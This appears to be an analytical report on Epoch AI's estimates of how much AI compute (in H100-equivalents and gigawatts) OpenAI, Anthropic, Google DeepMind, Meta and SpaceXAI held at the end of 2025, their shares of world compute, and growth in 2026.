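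The two methods differ by only 6% for 2025. Neither is that precise, so some of the agreement must be luck, but it makes a large error in the power conversion less likely. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000), about 30% more than the power method's roughly 385,000 (276,000 to 485,000). Annual totals don't show in which months spending rose, and the spending estimate would be lower if spending surged in early 2025 rather than late 2024. Epoch AI prefers the power method for both years because it needs fewer assumptions.

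Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 offers weaker support. It mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, whose cloud purchases accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue. Companies often disclose this when a customer reaches 10% of revenue, although Nvidia didn't say whether this one had. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and 1.74 million would be about 13% of that.

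### Anthropic

Anthropic hasn't published its capacity for 2025. The main evidence is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of the year, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9 GW. OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity and had a reason to understate it. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, which also covers most of the error that would result if OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings.

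Anthropic's chips are more varied than OpenAI's. Its stock market prospectus, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports, lists Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and both Nvidia and AMD chips. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about 52% of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt. It assigns the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which have similar efficiencies averaging 977 H100e per megawatt:

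0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 860 H100e per MW

1,380 MW × 860 ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's compute by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. The power figure is the weakest input because the estimate is proportional to it. Anthropic would have had about 860,000 H100e at 1.0 GW and over 1.6 million at 1.9 GW.

Anthropic's cloud bills suggest that it uses less compute than OpenAI's memo implies. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023. The Information, a technology news site, reported cloud bills of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. The 2025 bill was about 42% of OpenAI's, whereas the memo put Anthropic's power at about 74% of OpenAI's.

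Epoch AI offers several possible explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and paid for only a few months of it. Trainium chips and TPUs may also be cheaper to rent than Nvidia chips, and they provide less compute per megawatt than Blackwells. Or the memo and the reported bill may cover different things.

These explanations would have to account for a large gap. Assuming smooth growth, Anthropic was spending almost $11 billion a year by the end of 2025. For 1.19 million H100e, that is just over $1 per H100e per hour, about 40% less than the price that OpenAI's bill implies. At OpenAI's price, the same money would have paid for only about 720,000 H100e.

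The chips at Amazon's data centres make a total as low as 720,000 H100e hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. An Amazon site in Mississippi had about 200,000 H100e more, and Anthropic was probably its main user too, though the evidence for that is weaker. Together the campuses probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e. A total of 720,000 would have left little room for the large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rented from Amazon and Google.

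Amazon's count of its chips is consistent with this. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips it had deployed by early 2026 would draw about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW went to Trainium2, Anthropic was using around 58% of those chips, which is plausible for by far the largest outside customer. Nobody has published a count of Anthropic's other chips, which the model estimates supplied more than half of its compute, or about 650,000 H100e. The bill is a good reason to take the lower half of the 90% interval seriously, but the campuses make a figure far below that interval unlikely.

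There is no power figure for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute from spending alone. Spending of about $3.6 billion a year, at $1.95 per H100e-hour, gives 209,000 H100e (145,000 to 298,000). Given the 2025 estimate, this would mean that Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in a year. The true growth may have been slower, because the two estimates use different kinds of evidence and spending gives a lower estimate than power for 2025.

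### Google DeepMind

To estimate DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owned at the end of 2025: about 1.23 million H100e from Nvidia and 3.73 million H100e of TPUs. The median total is 4.98 million H100e. Allowing for the deployment lag, about 69% of that, or 3.42 million H100e, was running.

The next step is to divide the running chips between Google Cloud, which sells computing to outside customers, and the rest of the company. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's computing capacity would go to Cloud in 2025, and the company expected "just over half" to go there in 2026. It is unclear whether Google measures capacity in power, money or processing speed, but Epoch AI largely accepts the statement as given.

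Cloud's half isn't all for outsiders' work. It includes most of the computing that runs Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for business customers. DeepMind's part of the total is therefore the sum of its parts of the two halves:

0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% ≈ 46%

3.42 million × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 35% is DeepMind's estimated share of Cloud's compute, and the 57% is its estimated share of everything else. "DeepMind" is a loose label here, because the estimate includes compute used to run Gemini in products that other Google teams may manage, such as the AI summaries in Google Search.

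Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google Cloud's compute by comparing Google with its competitors. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranked Anthropic first in sales of AI models to businesses, OpenAI second and Google third. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference, so Google probably needed less than that to serve Gemini to businesses. Since Cloud had around 2 million H100e, DeepMind's share of it was probably less than half. This comparison suggests an upper limit but does little to set a lower one, and the model uses a range of 20% to 60%.

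The internal share is the weakest input. Some evidence comes from "Alphabet-level activities", an expense line in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet. These expenses rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet says they primarily reflect shared AI research and development, but they also include some legal, personnel and charitable costs. OpenAI's research and development expenses were $19 billion in 2025, including about $8 billion for compute, and it used about 900,000 of its H100e for research and development.

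Google probably gets more compute for its money than OpenAI does, because it mostly uses its own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates Google's cost at under $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the expense line went on compute, DeepMind would have had over 1 million H100e for research and training alone. Epoch AI uses the 50% share only as an illustration and thinks the result may be too high. It concludes that the accounts are weak evidence for a figure on the order of 1 million.

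SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's compute. If Google's statement that half its compute goes to Cloud is also right, only about 10% would be left for running Gemini in consumer products and for all of Google's advertising, search, translation, maps and self-driving work. Advertising alone could need a lot of compute, since Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and Meta uses much of its AI compute to recommend posts and advertisements.

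Both the accounts and the SemiAnalysis estimate would be consistent with a DeepMind share above 57% once inference for consumer products is added. The main argument for a lower share is Google's many other uses. The model allows for a share of 40% to 80%. It also assumes that if DeepMind's share of one half is high, its share of the other tends to be high too, which widens the final interval. DeepMind's share of all Google's running compute could then be from about a third to two thirds.

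It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's median is 10% above DeepMind's, but DeepMind's interval extends much higher. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the published intervals imply about a 40% chance that DeepMind had more. DeepMind's median was slightly ahead for the end of 2024, at 420,000 H100e, but that estimate is even less reliable because Google hadn't said how it divided its compute that year. Epoch AI assumed a DeepMind share of between 25% and 75%, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess".

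### Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI

Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the running compute to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's most advanced models, and adds about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have rented, for a total of 996,000. The 52% share is the least certain input, with a range of 33% to 80%. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute that Meta added in 2025 to the division, while analysts on a mid-2025 podcast thought that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that capital spending included items unrelated to AI, so the division could still have received a large majority of the AI chips. Meta's hiring drive later in 2025 suggests that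 the division's share was rising. Even so, the division would have needed all of Meta's running chips to match OpenAI's median, unless Meta was renting far more than its contracts suggest. Meta's large cloud deals had only just begun, and CoreWeave's chief executive said that the capacity CoreWeave was providing would come online in 2026.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its compute was at two sites near Memphis that its parent, SpaceX, has described in public statements. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100e, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 Blackwells, or 278,000 H100e. A second phase of Colossus 2 was running by April 2026, and Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of it was already running at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI's rented compute is harder to estimate because SpaceX's accounts combine cloud spending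 with other infrastructure costs. SpaceXAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s at Oracle in 2024 and may have kept renting them. The model allows 30,000 to 120,000 H100e for rented compute, which brings the total to 635,000. The Epoch AI announcement lists 615,000 (551,000 to 700,000). Either figure puts SpaceXAI fifth, with little more than a third of OpenAI's compute.

### Models that run in other companies' clouds

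Anthropic's total is supposed to include the chips that other companies' clouds use to run its models, while OpenAI's total probably excludes such chips. The argument for counting them is that they earn the developer revenue by serving its models, as its other inference chips do. The arguments against counting them are that the developer keeps less of the revenue and may not control the chips, so it may be unable to move them to research.

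Epoch AI counts revenue the way each company does. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, OpenAI recorded only its own 20% share of the revenue. When Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, Anthropic records all the revenue, including the part it passes on to them.

The compute left out of OpenAI's total could be large. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models might add about 25% to that total, with 50% as an upper limit. By September, it considered roughly 25% a high estimate. An extra 25% would bring OpenAI to almost 2.2 million H100e.

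For Anthropic, the calculation starts with the $360 million that it reportedly passed on to cloud companies in 2025. These companies reportedly receive about half of the gross profit on sales made through them. If the gross margin was between 40% and 80%, their cut was 20% to 40% of the revenue, so the sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates about $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue. Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training rather than inference, so Epoch AI concludes that serving these customers used only about 10% of Anthropic's compute. If sales were at the top of the range, the share could approach 20%.

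Later evidence also points to a modest share. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's early 2026 revenue rate of $30 billion would have been $8 billion lower, or about a quarter, under OpenAI's accounting rules. This suggests that somewhat more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came through other companies' clouds. But *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If the cloud services needed about as much compute per dollar of revenue as Anthropic's other products, they would have used around a tenth of its compute.

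Anthropic's 2025 total may not include these chips. Anthropic's reported spending probably covers them, but the total comes from the power figure in OpenAI's memo, and OpenAI may have counted differently. In May, Epoch AI treated the chips as missing and thought they would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total.

The choice of definition also affects the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. On the published figures, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Removing a tenth of Anthropic's compute raises the ratio to about 1.6. Adding 25% to OpenAI's compute instead raises it to about 1.8. OpenAI's claim to the chips at Microsoft has since weakened, because under the April 2026 agreement it no longer receives a share of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models.

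## The leading developer's share at the end of 2025, and how uncertain it is

If chips took one quarter to get from sale to use, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e made up about 11% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind's 1.58 million about 10%. Other lags give different results:

| World total (million H100e) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (everything sold, no lag) | 8.7% | 7.9% |
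| 16 (one-quarter lag) | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| 12 (two-quarter lag) | 14.5% | 13.2% |

The first row is a floor, because it compares the developers' running chips with all chips sold, including those still waiting for installation.

In May 2026, Epoch AI published its range of 10% to 15% for OpenAI's share, using a rounded figure of 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI's compute. Dividing that by 16 million and 12 million gives 10.6% and 14.2%, so the range seems to reflect little besides the two lags. It doesn't explicitly account for errors in the estimate of OpenAI's compute, which has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, or in the count of chips sold.

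### Why the extremes don't go together

Dividing the top of OpenAI's interval by the smallest world total, and the bottom by the largest, would include those errors but give too wide a range, 6% to 18%. The 18% comes from dividing 2.19 million by 12 million, two figures that are hard to reconcile.

A world total of 12 million H100e requires a long lag between when chips are sold and when they start running. In that case, many of the Blackwells that Nvidia sold in 2025 were not yet running, so more of the power OpenAI added that year must have gone to Hoppers, which provide little more than half as much compute per megawatt. A longer lag therefore lowers the estimates of both OpenAI's compute and the world total. OpenAI could have had 2.19 million H100e only if many of its chips were new, which suggests a short lag and a larger world total.

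Applying the same lag to the world and to each developer, including the 17% fall or 16% rise that it can cause in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, gives roughly these results:

| Lag | World, running | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 18 million | 2.02 million (11.2%) | 1.99 million (11.1%) |
| One quarter | 16 million | 1.74 million (10.9%) | 1.72 million (10.8%) |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 1.44 million (12.0%) | 1.26 million (10.5%) |

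The 1.72 million figure for DeepMind assumes a one-quarter delay before new chips are running. It is higher than DeepMind's published median because excluding the chips Google bought in the last quarter of 2025 leaves about 75% of its chips running, compared with 69% at the model's middle value.

So the lag hardly changes either share, even though it changes the world total by a third. The 14.5% in the first table holds only if OpenAI's chips came online in about one quarter while the average chip took two. This is possible, since cloud companies may have hurried to install chips for such a large customer, but there's no direct evidence for it.

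Using a single lag for all chips is also a simplification. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start work almost immediately. If the stock triples each year, about 56% of all chips sold would be running, compared with 33% under a uniform one-year lag. Uneven delays like these would make the world total larger than an estimate based on a typical lag, and OpenAI's share a little smaller.

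Errors in chip prices largely cancel out in the shares of owners such as Microsoft, but not in OpenAI's. OpenAI's compute is estimated from its power capacity, so an error in the world total changes its share by nearly the same percentage. Nvidia's own sales figures imply that the world total is about 5% too low, and correcting this would reduce OpenAI's share from 10.9% to 10.4%.

OpenAI's share was probably between 8% and 14%, according to a calculation for this report that combines the remaining errors and assumes they are independent. Without the lag, the uncertainty in OpenAI's compute is roughly 24% downwards and 19% upwards. The calculation also assumes that the count of chips sold could be wrong by 15% in either direction, which is generous given that past revisions were around 5%. This fuller range is about one percentage point wider than the published range and sits lower.

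### The share from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. For comparison, if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the world's running compute at the end of each year equals the total that chipmakers had sold by the end of that September.

| End of | OpenAI (million H100e) | World, running (million H100e) | Share of running compute | Share of compute sold |
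|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.10 | about 1.1 | about 10% | about 6% |
| 2024 | 0.39 | about 5.0 | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 1.74 | about 16 | 10.9% | 8.7% |

The 2023 share is the least reliable. OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 0.2 GW for that year, and the bars in its chart match the rounded labels, so the true capacity could have been between 0.15 and 0.25 GW. Rounding alone could put the share between 7% and 12%. The same rounding error is less than 3% of the 2025 capacity.

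The world total for 2023 is also too low, because it leaves out the oldest chips and several makers' early sales. Growth rates from Epoch AI give a rough check on the sales data for that year. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, it grew from 6.7 million, an increase of 13.3 million. That was 2.7 times the compute added in 2024, so about 4.9 million was added that year, which leaves 1.7 million at the end of 2023. This is close to the 1.6 million obtained by adding up quarterly sales, but both figures probably miss some of the same old chips. If another 300,000 H100e of those were still running, OpenAI's share at the end of 2023 would have been 7.5%, almost the same as a year later, so the apparent fall in 2024 may not be real.

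The evidence for the rise in 2025 is stronger. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold while the world's running compute grew about 3.2-fold. OpenAI disclosed its power for both years in the same chart, so if it meant the power of whole buildings, both years' estimates would be lower but the growth would be about the same. OpenAI got around 12% of the compute that came online during 2025, compared with its 7.7% share of the total at the start of the year.

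But the estimates based on OpenAI's cloud bills show almost no rise in its share. They put OpenAI at 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 10.1% of the world total, and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, or 10.3%. The power figures deserve more weight, because annual bills don't show when in the year spending rose. OpenAI's share therefore probably rose in 2025, perhaps by about three percentage points.

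### Who was in the lead

OpenAI had the highest median compute estimate at the end of 2025, but its interval overlaps with DeepMind's, and there is about a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute. Applying the same one-quarter lag to both makes their estimates nearly equal. The leading developer's share is therefore a different quantity from OpenAI's share, and probably a larger one.

Rolling two dice shows why. Each die averages 3.5, but the higher of the two averages almost 4.5, because a low roll on one die doesn't matter if the other comes up high. Similarly, if OpenAI had less compute than its median estimate, DeepMind may have had more than that median, which would make DeepMind the leader.

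Epoch AI doesn't publish an estimate for the leader as such, so the following calculation is this report's own. It treats each developer's interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a different width on each side of the median, and assumes that the errors are independent. The chance that nobody had more than 1.74 million H100e is the product of the chances for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's lab:

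0.50 × 0.63 × 0.96 × 0.97 ≈ 0.29

SpaceXAI's chance of having more is close to zero. So there was about a 70% chance that at least one developer had more than OpenAI's median. To find the leader's median, the threshold has to rise until the product reaches one half, which happens at about 1.89 million:

0.72 × 0.73 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.50

That is 11.8% of 16 million H100e. The leader's 90% interval is about 1.45 to 2.6 million H100e, or 9% to 16% of the same total. In this calculation, OpenAI leads in just over half of cases and DeepMind in just under 40%. Anthropic or Meta's lab leads in the remaining 8% or so.

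The errors aren't independent, because a long lag lowers the estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind together. The true median for the leader is therefore probably a little closer to 1.74 million. Anthropic's chance of leading is also too high here. Epoch AI says Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI", and OpenAI had raised about 50% more money than Anthropic by the end of 2025. That leaves OpenAI and DeepMind as the two realistic candidates, and "about 11% or 12%" is a fair summary of the share for whichever of them led.

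For the end of 2024, DeepMind had the higher median estimate, at 420,000 H100e or 8.4% of the running total. Its interval, 214,000 to 775,000, is so wide that the leader's share could easily have been as high that year as in 2025.

### The five developers together

The five medians for the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of all compute sold, 38% of running compute with a one-quarter lag, and 51% with a two-quarter lag. The 51% figure seems to cast doubt on Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably had less than half of the world total.

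Here too, the lag lowers both the developers' compute and the world total. With a two-quarter lag throughout, OpenAI and DeepMind fall to 1.44 and 1.26 million. Meta's lab falls to about 0.83 million, and Anthropic to perhaps 1.1 million, because some of its Nvidia chips would be older models. SpaceXAI stays at about 0.6 million, because the evidence for its two main sites is about chips that were already running. Together the five developers then have about 5.3 million, or 44% of the world total of 12 million.

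With a one-quarter lag, the five would have needed 8 million H100e to reach half. Their total would be 8.8 million if every one were at the top of its 90% interval, so reaching 8 million would require nearly all the estimates to be far too low at once.

The conclusion is less certain if the count includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI thinks these could add up to about 5% of the world total. With a two-quarter lag, that would bring the five to roughly 49%, which is too close to half to tell whether their actual share is above or below it.

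The five developers' joint share rose by around nine percentage points during 2025. Their median estimates for the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100e, or 29% of the running total. Anthropic's estimated share rose from about 4% to over 7%, though the estimates for the two years use different kinds of evidence.

### Developers missing from the data

Epoch AI's user data cover only US developers so far, partly because Epoch AI knows the US industry better. The project is also meant to cover leading Chinese labs, but Epoch AI hasn't estimated their compute yet.

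It is very unlikely that a Chinese lab was the leader, given China's total compute. About 10% of the compute sold since 2022 was in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At the end of 2025, 10% would have been 2 million H100e sold, or about 1.6 million running with a one-quarter lag. To match OpenAI, a single lab would have needed more than all of the running chips. Even with the highest estimate for smuggling, which gives Chinese companies nearly 14% of the world total, it would have needed about four fifths of them, and several large Chinese companies share this compute. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which neither figure includes, but a lab would have had to rent a very large number to close the gap.

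Microsoft and Amazon are harder to rule out, because both own a lot of chips and develop their own models. Epoch AI says these efforts could be "quite compute-rich".

Amazon owned a little over 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running. Anthropic was probably using 500,000 to 700,000 of those, counting only Trainium chips. Amazon therefore had well under 1.74 million for its own models, even before subtracting what other cloud customers used.

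Microsoft had more, owning about 3.2 million H100e, of which around 2.5 million were probably running. It also rented chips from CoreWeave, where one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of revenue in 2025. If that customer had the same share of CoreWeave's chips, that would add about 600,000, minus those not yet installed. Microsoft's own model developers would have needed well over half of this combined total to pass OpenAI. But OpenAI and Azure's other customers rented a great deal from Microsoft, which also needed chips to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Microsoft's developers could have led only if very little was left for these other uses.

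### Other units

OpenAI's share is almost the same whether measured in electrical power or H100e. At the efficiencies in Epoch AI's models, the world's 16 million H100e would draw very roughly 17 GW of IT power, and OpenAI's 1.9 GW would be 11% of that. This is weak support for the estimate, since OpenAI's H100e figure was derived from its power. Anthropic's share is slightly higher when measured in power, because its Trainium chips deliver less compute per megawatt. Its 1.4 GW would be about 8% of the 17 GW, compared with 7.4% of the world's compute.

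Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its stored data, often limits how fast a model can produce text. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated the combined bandwidth of AI chips shipped from 2022 to the end of 2025 at about 70 million terabytes per second. Epoch AI's documentation gives a narrow 90% interval of 68 to 75 million. The estimate is difficult mainly because Nvidia reports its two main Hopper models, the H100 and H200, together, although the H200 has much faster memory.

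The same difficulty affects OpenAI's total memory bandwidth. At the end of 2025, its fleet included an estimated 430,000 or so Blackwells, with 8 terabytes per second each, and about 640,000 Hoppers, with 3.35 terabytes per second for each H100 or 4.8 for each H200. Together they had 5.6 to 6.5 million terabytes per second, or 8% to 9% of the bandwidth of all chips shipped. OpenAI had 8.7% of the arithmetic speed of all chips sold, so measuring by bandwidth instead hardly changes its share either.

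The choice matters more for agentic inference, which means running AI agents that work through long tasks. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. Li (2026) introduced the measure behind that result in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

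The two growth rates imply that the chips added during the year provided about 2.25 times as much agentic inference capacity per H100e as the old stock. If the world started the year with one unit of each kind of capacity, it added 1.6 units of compute and 3.6 units of agentic inference.

This would favour a developer with newer chips. Blackwells made up about 63% of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025, but only around 40% of the world's. If each H100e of Blackwell compute counts as 2.25 and every other H100e counts as 1, OpenAI's share rises from 10.9% to about 13%. This is only an illustration, because Li's year runs to mid-2026 and includes newer chips than OpenAI had in 2025, and Google's newest TPUs would also need extra weight. Still, a lab's share of the world's capacity to run agents could differ from its share of H100e by a couple of percentage points.

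### Which errors matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their central values. Unless marked otherwise, the result is OpenAI's share with a one-quarter lag, which is 10.9% before any input is changed.

| Source of error or choice | Resulting share |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's part of Google's running compute, 32% to 67% | 6.8% to 14.3% (DeepMind) |
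| OpenAI's power figures describe whole buildings (a 10% chance) | 6.4% to 9.9% |
| OpenAI's power figures are inaccurate for other reasons | 9.4% to 12.6% |
| Power drawn by equipment other than the AI servers | 9.2% to 12.4% |
| World sales 15% higher or lower | 9.5% to 12.8% |
| Counting OpenAI models that Microsoft runs | up to 13.6% |
| Measuring agentic inference capacity | about 13% |
| Lag of half a quarter to two quarters, the same for everyone | 10.9% to 12.0% |
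| Rounding in OpenAI's power figures | 10.7% to 11.1% |

The first uncertainty is DeepMind's share, which can only raise the leader's share. OpenAI would lead with about 11% if DeepMind had just 6.8%, while DeepMind would be well ahead if it had 14.3%. If OpenAI meant whole buildings, the leader's share would be lower, but probably only down to around 10%, because DeepMind would then probably have led with that share.

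The lag ranks near the bottom of the table even though it is the largest uncertainty in the world total. It would rank much higher if OpenAI's chips came online faster or more slowly than other companies'. Better sales data would help only a little, since a 15% error in the world count moves the share by less than two percentage points. A statement from Google about how much compute DeepMind uses would do more to settle who led and by how much.

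## How the largest developers' compute grew in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic will probably each end 2026 with around three times as much data-centre power as they had a year earlier. Their compute will grow a little faster than their power, because newer chips are more efficient. The evidence for 2026 is a mix of forecasts, spending figures and contracts, and is weaker than the evidence for 2025.

### Power at the end of the year

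In its April 2026 memo to investors, the source of the 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic, OpenAI also said it had identified more than 8 GW of capacity and was planning 30 GW by 2030, according to the newsletter writer taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI also expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts, which Epoch AI interprets as a target for 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, OpenAI's power would have to grow 2.5-fold in both 2026 and 2027, reaching about 4.8 GW at the end of 2026.

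The memo put Anthropic at only 3 to 4 GW by then, but OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number, and Anthropic has since rented a lot of capacity from SpaceX. *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) cites a higher projection of 5 GW from Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic would both end the year above 5 GW.

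| Developer | End of 2025 (GW) | Forecasts for end of 2026 (GW) | Forecasts for end of 2027 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 | 5–6 (third parties cited by Epoch AI); above 5 (Patel) | low double digits (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 3–4 (OpenAI); 5 (Measured AI); 5–6 (third parties cited by Epoch AI); above 5 (Patel) | 7–8 (OpenAI); 9.5 (Measured AI) |

These forecasts may not be independent, since few firms follow data centres closely enough to make such forecasts. Google and Meta don't say how much power their AI labs use. SpaceXAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e, but it now rents much of its compute to others.

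### What the spending implies

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would come to $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. If spending grows smoothly, it will reach a rate of about $83 billion a year by the end of December. OpenAI was paying about $12.9 million a year per megawatt at the end of 2025, and at that price $83 billion would buy about 6.4 GW. But Epoch AI says rental prices rose by around 30% in early 2026. If OpenAI paid 30% more for all its compute, it would get only about 5 GW. Its older contracts presumably kept their old prices, so a total between 5 and 6.4 GW is more likely, which agrees fairly well with the forecasts.

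Anthropic's spending is better documented because the company has filed to sell shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter expense was for short-term compute, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts.

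The other $4.9 billion is equivalent to $19.5 billion a year. Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, so this would buy 1.3 to 1.9 GW. It would buy 2.4 GW at the roughly $8 million per megawatt that Anthropic seems to have paid in 2025. The short-term compute might add between 0.4 GW, at the price of the SpaceX rental described below, and 1.3 GW, at $15 million per megawatt. Anthropic's average capacity in the third quarter was therefore between 1.7 and 3.7 GW.

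That range is too wide to show which forecast is right. Smooth growth to 5 GW at the end of December would have put Anthropic at about 3.1 GW in mid-August, while growth to 3.5 GW would have put it at 2.5 GW. Both mid-August figures are consistent with the compute bill, though 3.1 GW would require fairly low prices.

### The SpaceX rentals

Anthropic initially rented Colossus 1 to get a large number of working chips at once. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing SpaceX's prospectus, reports that the rental costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and covers more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts. The site's compute equals about a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

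The price works out to $50 million per megawatt per year, more than three times the top of Patel's usual range. Epoch AI's account of the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, which would make the price per megawatt lower. Either way, Anthropic was willing to pay far more than normal to get compute quickly, and its spending bought less capacity per dollar in 2026 than in 2025.

Forlini reports that between May and October, Anthropic signed agreements to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. Two of the agreements come to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter, nearly the same as Anthropic's short-term bill.

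When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, Anthropic's share rose and SpaceXAI's fell by the same amount, because renting an existing site doesn't add to the world total. The change may be temporary, because either company can end the two agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up this capacity first, since it costs more than the alternatives and Anthropic says it plans to replace short-term compute with long-term compute.

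### Why a commitment is not capacity

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its current spending. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that leases Anthropic had signed but not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion. New and amended agreements after June added roughly $245 billion more.

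Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, partly because the filing's measures overlap and partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Reports on the October filing gave $542 billion to $567 billion, including an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute for 2028 to 2031. The total in the November 2 amendment was $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion, the total from the November 10 amendment. Only $70.7 billion of that, or 8%, is due in the year after September 2026, and about half is due before the end of 2030.

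A lease that starts in 2028 adds nothing to Anthropic's compute in 2026, because someone first has to build the site, connect the power, and buy and install the chips. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. For the data centres it now leases for its own use, it secures the building first and often chooses the chips later. One of these is a 330-megawatt campus in Louisiana, where the developer Hut 8 began work in October 2026 and the first compute should be running in the second quarter of 2027.

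Some of the capacity may never arrive, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments either depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, facilities or permits, or can be cancelled. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure its building. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion falls after September 2027, so these conditions matter little for 2026.

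Other commitments are firmer. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

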